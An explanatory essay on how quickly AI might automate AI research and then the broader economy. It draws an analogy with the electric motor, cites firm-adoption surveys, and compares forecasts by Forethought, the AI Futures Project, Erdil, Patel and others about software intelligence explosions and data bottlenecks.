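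People who expect faster change reply that a motor could not design the factory it needed, whereas AI can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draw up a new division of work and train the staff. The table applies this argument to the main causes of the motor's delay.

| What delayed the motor | Rough equivalent for AI | How far AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Few engineers knew how to design the new layouts | Few managers know how to organise work around AI | A great deal, since every copy can use what one has learned |
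| Old factories still worked | Old software, contracts and procedures still work | Owners would replace them sooner if the gain were large |
| Most places had no cheap electricity | Some workplaces have no sensors, digital records or suitable machines | AI can plan the equipment, but someone has to build and install it |

The second row depends on how good AI becomes. In the factory example, the owner kept the old building when the electric one saved $10 per item in running costs and scrapped it when the electric one saved $20. An AI that does a task slightly more cheaply than a person gives a company little reason to reorganise. One that does most of the company's work at a tenth of the cost would make delay very expensive, and new competitors could build their businesses around it from the start.

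If Fiszbein and colleagues are right, the third row mattered most for the motor, and it is also where AI's planning ability helps least. However, much office work already takes place on computers, so many companies have more of the assets AI needs than a factory in 1900 had of those the motor needed.

Those who expect rapid change also cite chatbots, which reached a billion users within a few years. Chatbots could spread this quickly because they needed only generic assets that people already had, such as phones, computers and internet connections. People could also try one without asking their employer or rearranging anything. The electric motor would have spread faster too if every factory in 1885 had been wired for electricity. The number of chatbot users therefore shows that access is easy, but it is weak evidence of how fast companies will change their work.

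Narayanan and Kapoor also stress how little many people use the technology. They cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which produces text or images. Many used it only occasionally, so it assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

### How far have firms changed their work?

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary with the question and the firms surveyed. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, the share using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau then asked about use in any part of the business, and the share was about 18% by the end of the year. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, February 2026) reports that about 70% of firms used AI, based on a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Census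 Bureau's survey includes many very small businesses, which probably explains part of the difference.

More than 80% of the firms in the executives' survey reported that AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may not notice small effects, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) also found no measurable effect on earnings or hours when they linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Chatbots saved their users about 3% of working time on average, but a worker who saves an hour a week may spend it on other tasks, and the employer gains little unless someone changes what the job involves.

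Few firms had made such changes. In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 21% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said they had fundamentally redesigned at least some of their work around it. Of the 25 practices McKinsey examined, redesigning work was the most strongly linked to higher profits. McKinsey sells advice on redesigning work, and some firms may be better at both redesigning work and making a profit. But the result resembles Damron's finding that mills gained much more from full electrification than from adding some electric power to an old system.

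Most of this evidence describes chatbots and other early tools. Agents that can complete hours of work on their own became common only in 2026. Productivity studies usually appear a year or more after the events they measure, so the surveys cannot show how quickly firms are reorganising around agents.

AI companies have changed their own work much faster. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most of the new code, engineers increasingly supervise agents instead of typing code. Software companies already had most of the assets this required, including complete digital records of their code, automatic tests and tools for undoing mistakes. A construction company that wanted to hand over as much of its work to AI would first need accurate digital plans, sensors on its sites, machines that software can control, and a way to catch mistakes before the concrete sets.

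## How much delay do forecasters expect?

AI companies already have most of what they need to hand their research to AI, but construction firms and hospitals don't have most of what they need to hand over their work. The date when AI automates AI research can therefore be delayed separately from the date when it automates the rest of the economy.

Suppose that AI matches human AI researchers at the start of 2028. A one-year software phase then makes it superhuman at AI research, and another year of deployment teaches it most other jobs. These dates are invented for illustration. The table shows the effect of delaying one part of this timetable, with all dates referring to the start of the year.

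| Assumption | Superhuman AI research | Broad automation |
|---|---|---|
| No extra delay | 2029 | 2030 |
| Software phase takes two years | 2030 | 2031 |
| Deployment takes ten years | 2029 | 2039 |
| AI matches human researchers three years later | 2032 | 2033 |

Doubling the software phase delays both superhuman AI research and broad automation by a year. Extending deployment to ten years delays broad automation, including of jobs such as nursing, by nine years. Superhuman AI research would still arrive in 2029, so governments would have no extra time to prepare for it.

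Companies are already deploying AI and recording work, but the timetable assumes that deployment starts only when the software phase ends. If they had done two of the ten years' work by 2029, broad automation would arrive in 2037.

### Where forecasters place the delay

Tom Davidson has made forecasts for both phases. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, simulates the software phase. In a September 2026 essay, Davidson estimates how much delay data shortages would add.

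The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has some of the shortest timelines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at almost all mental work, arrives during 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the group's latest view in November 2026. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, expects full automation much later. Patel (2026) reported this view in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, after recording a conversation between Erdil and Kokotajlo.

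| Author | Date | Phase affected | Size of delay, or expected speed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | April 2025 | Software | About a year from automated coding to superintelligence | AI speeds up its own research |
| Davidson and Houlden, for Forethought | August 2025 | Software | About 60% for more than three years of progress in one; about 20% for more than ten | AI research feeds back on itself, but discoveries get harder |
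| Davidson, for Forethought | September 2026 | Software | Would be surprised if data limits more than doubled its length | AI loses human examples to learn from |
| Davidson, for Forethought | September 2026 | Deployment | Most work in competitive industries within a year | AI will learn a job from as little data as a person |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Software | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027; 35–65% for AI able to do all white-collar work before 2028 | METR's evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic |
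| Reed, quoted by Transformer | 2026 | Automating research, and after | Several more years | New kinds of data take repeated attempts to collect and use |
| Sceptics described by Transformer | 2026 | Automating research, and after | "maybe five years, maybe 20, maybe longer" | AI needs new methods and real-world data |
| Erdil, reported by Patel | November 2026 | Broad automation | Median date of 2040 | Most gains come from automating ordinary work (argued in 2025) |

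Part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 exists because the forecasters are predicting different things. Lifland and colleagues are forecasting AI that could do all white-collar work, whether or not anyone uses it yet. Davidson's guess covers most work in competitive industries, and Erdil's date is for full automation.

### A simulation with no variable for data

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when an AI company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this 900-fold increase in research labour to make software progress only about eight times as fast at first (range 2 to 32), partly because the computing available for experiments stays fixed. Progress accelerates only while r is above one, and their median estimate of r is 1.2. They assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles in efficiency,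 reaching zero when software can improve no further. Starting from 1.2, r drops below one after about a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit, and progress then begins to slow.

They assume that half of recent AI progress came from extra computing, so with hardware fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software improvements. They give about a 40% chance of three years of overall progress within four months, and about a 10% chance of ten years of progress in that time.

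The simulation counts data as part of software, so a data shortage could enter it only through a lower r or a smaller initial speed-up. It also sets the elasticity of substitution between AI labour and experimental compute at one, which rules out a ceiling from a fixed amount of compute. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in the exact numbers.

Davidson's later judgement about data has to be added separately. If a software phase would have produced three years of progress in one year, and data shortages doubled its length, the same progress would take two years. That is still one and a half times the recent pace.

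Forethought also reports that Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency has recently grown about tenfold a year, so in their view the explosion would yield only about a year's worth of ordinary progress.

### How AI 2027's dates have moved

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* splits the software phase into milestones, such as an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster, and is cheap enough to run in many copies. Its forecasters relied heavily on estimates of how long people would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help. They also used intuitive judgement, because they thought there was too little evidence to rely on extrapolation alone.

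In the scenario, AI still needs far more data than people do in early 2027, but by the end of the year it learns more efficiently than people. That leaves little time for a data shortage to matter. When the group published the scenario, it considered 2027 the most likely year, though its members' median forecasts were somewhat later.

The forecast dates have since moved both later and earlier. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, largely because the group expected less help from partly automated research. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, going from automated coding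 to superintelligence would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of the scenario's one year.

Kokotajlo then moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after adding methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

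The November revision was much larger, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median arrival date was February 2027. The date was later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because that implied slower growth.

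All of this evidence is about AI research. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that the group's model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to an expert in everything as one more research milestone. People with longer timelines usually expect the delay at that step, because AI will need data from other fields. METR did not study that step. Tadepalli finds a data bottleneck plausible but has not settled on a view.

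Tadepalli also thinks growth in experimental compute probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration. If so, the extrapolations assume the company will keep adding chips.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the November revision but not its size, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

### Years or decades for everything else

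The sceptics' range of five to 20 years or more is Transformer's summary of one side of the debate, not a calculated estimate. It includes the time needed to discover new AI methods, so it is not an estimate of the delay from data alone. Reed did not quantify the delay in the original essay.

Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's 20% is compatible with a median of 2040 for full automation, because most of the remaining 80% can fall much later. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any game on Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

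While at Epoch AI in 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued that most of AI's value would come from automating work across the economy, not from automating research. In their view, AI improves mostly as it spreads through the economy, rather than in a separate software phase beforehand. They later co-founded Mechanize, which sells reinforcement learning environments, so they stand to profit if developers must build AI skills one at a time.

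Dwarkesh Patel is less sceptical than he was earlier in 2026, when he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his forecast after seeing METR's findings and AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answers.

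In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still says today's models lack basic learning abilities, and he has not concluded that they can do most office jobs. However, he now expects automated research to lead quickly to AI that can match experts outside computing too. Tadepalli says METR's evidence does not cover that step.

### Obstacles without durations

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind list seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence:

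- too little high-quality data
- too little money, hardware or natural resources
- limits of today's neural networks
- research that gets harder as it advances
- an inability to form new concepts
- a lack of good tests for superhuman ability
- a deliberate slowdown

Their table lists things that might counter each one, but gives no durations. They regard the size of each effect as an open research question.

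Some forecasters think the need for data could slow AI improvement without stopping it. This applies if progress comes mainly from larger models and more computing, since companies could use the same computing to generate and simulate more data.

They are less optimistic about AI forming new concepts. They doubt that a model trained only on scientific writing from before Newton could derive general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as calculus and electromagnetism. If superintelligence requires AI to form such ideas from raw measurements and check them against the world, experiments could limit the speed of the whole loop. In the timetable for 2028, that would lengthen the software phase and delay both superhuman AI research and broad automation.

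AI researchers mention computing more often than data as a possible constraint on automating AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Sixteen named something that could limit or change the path to automated AI research. Computing came up in 11 interviews and data in five. One company researcher saw no limit except perhaps data, which "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you".

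These counts are weak evidence about the size of any delay. The team invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, and had one person develop the categories. Someone who did not bring up data may still think it matters. The question about constraints was also about AI research, so the answers are of little help in estimating how long AI would take to learn nursing or construction. On that subject, another company researcher said AI companies had strong reasons to trade with the rest of the world, because they knew far less about every field except AI.

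### Which forecasts count data and equipment?

Davidson and Houlden include experimental compute in their equations, and the AI Futures Project's model also depends on compute. Neither model has a separate input for laboratories, robots or records of other people's work. Lifland and colleagues based their range of 35% to 65% on their overall judgement after looking at several models.

Davidson's 2026 essay examines each type of data shortage separately, but its limit of a doubling and its one year for deployment are guesses, as is Reed's figure of several years. Averaging these figures with the simulation results would not model the effect of data shortages, because the simulations have no variable that a slower supply of recordings would change.

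Binder's model of a robot-run economy counts equipment industry by industry. But it starts with AI that already has the necessary skills, so it leaves out the time needed to collect the data for learning those skills.

Davidson expects AI to learn most work in one year of deployment, but that year doesn't include the time needed to expand the supply of robots and electricity for physical work. That expansion takes years even in Binder's model. In the first timetable, AI could know how to do most jobs by 2030, but there could be too few robots to do the physical ones for years afterward.
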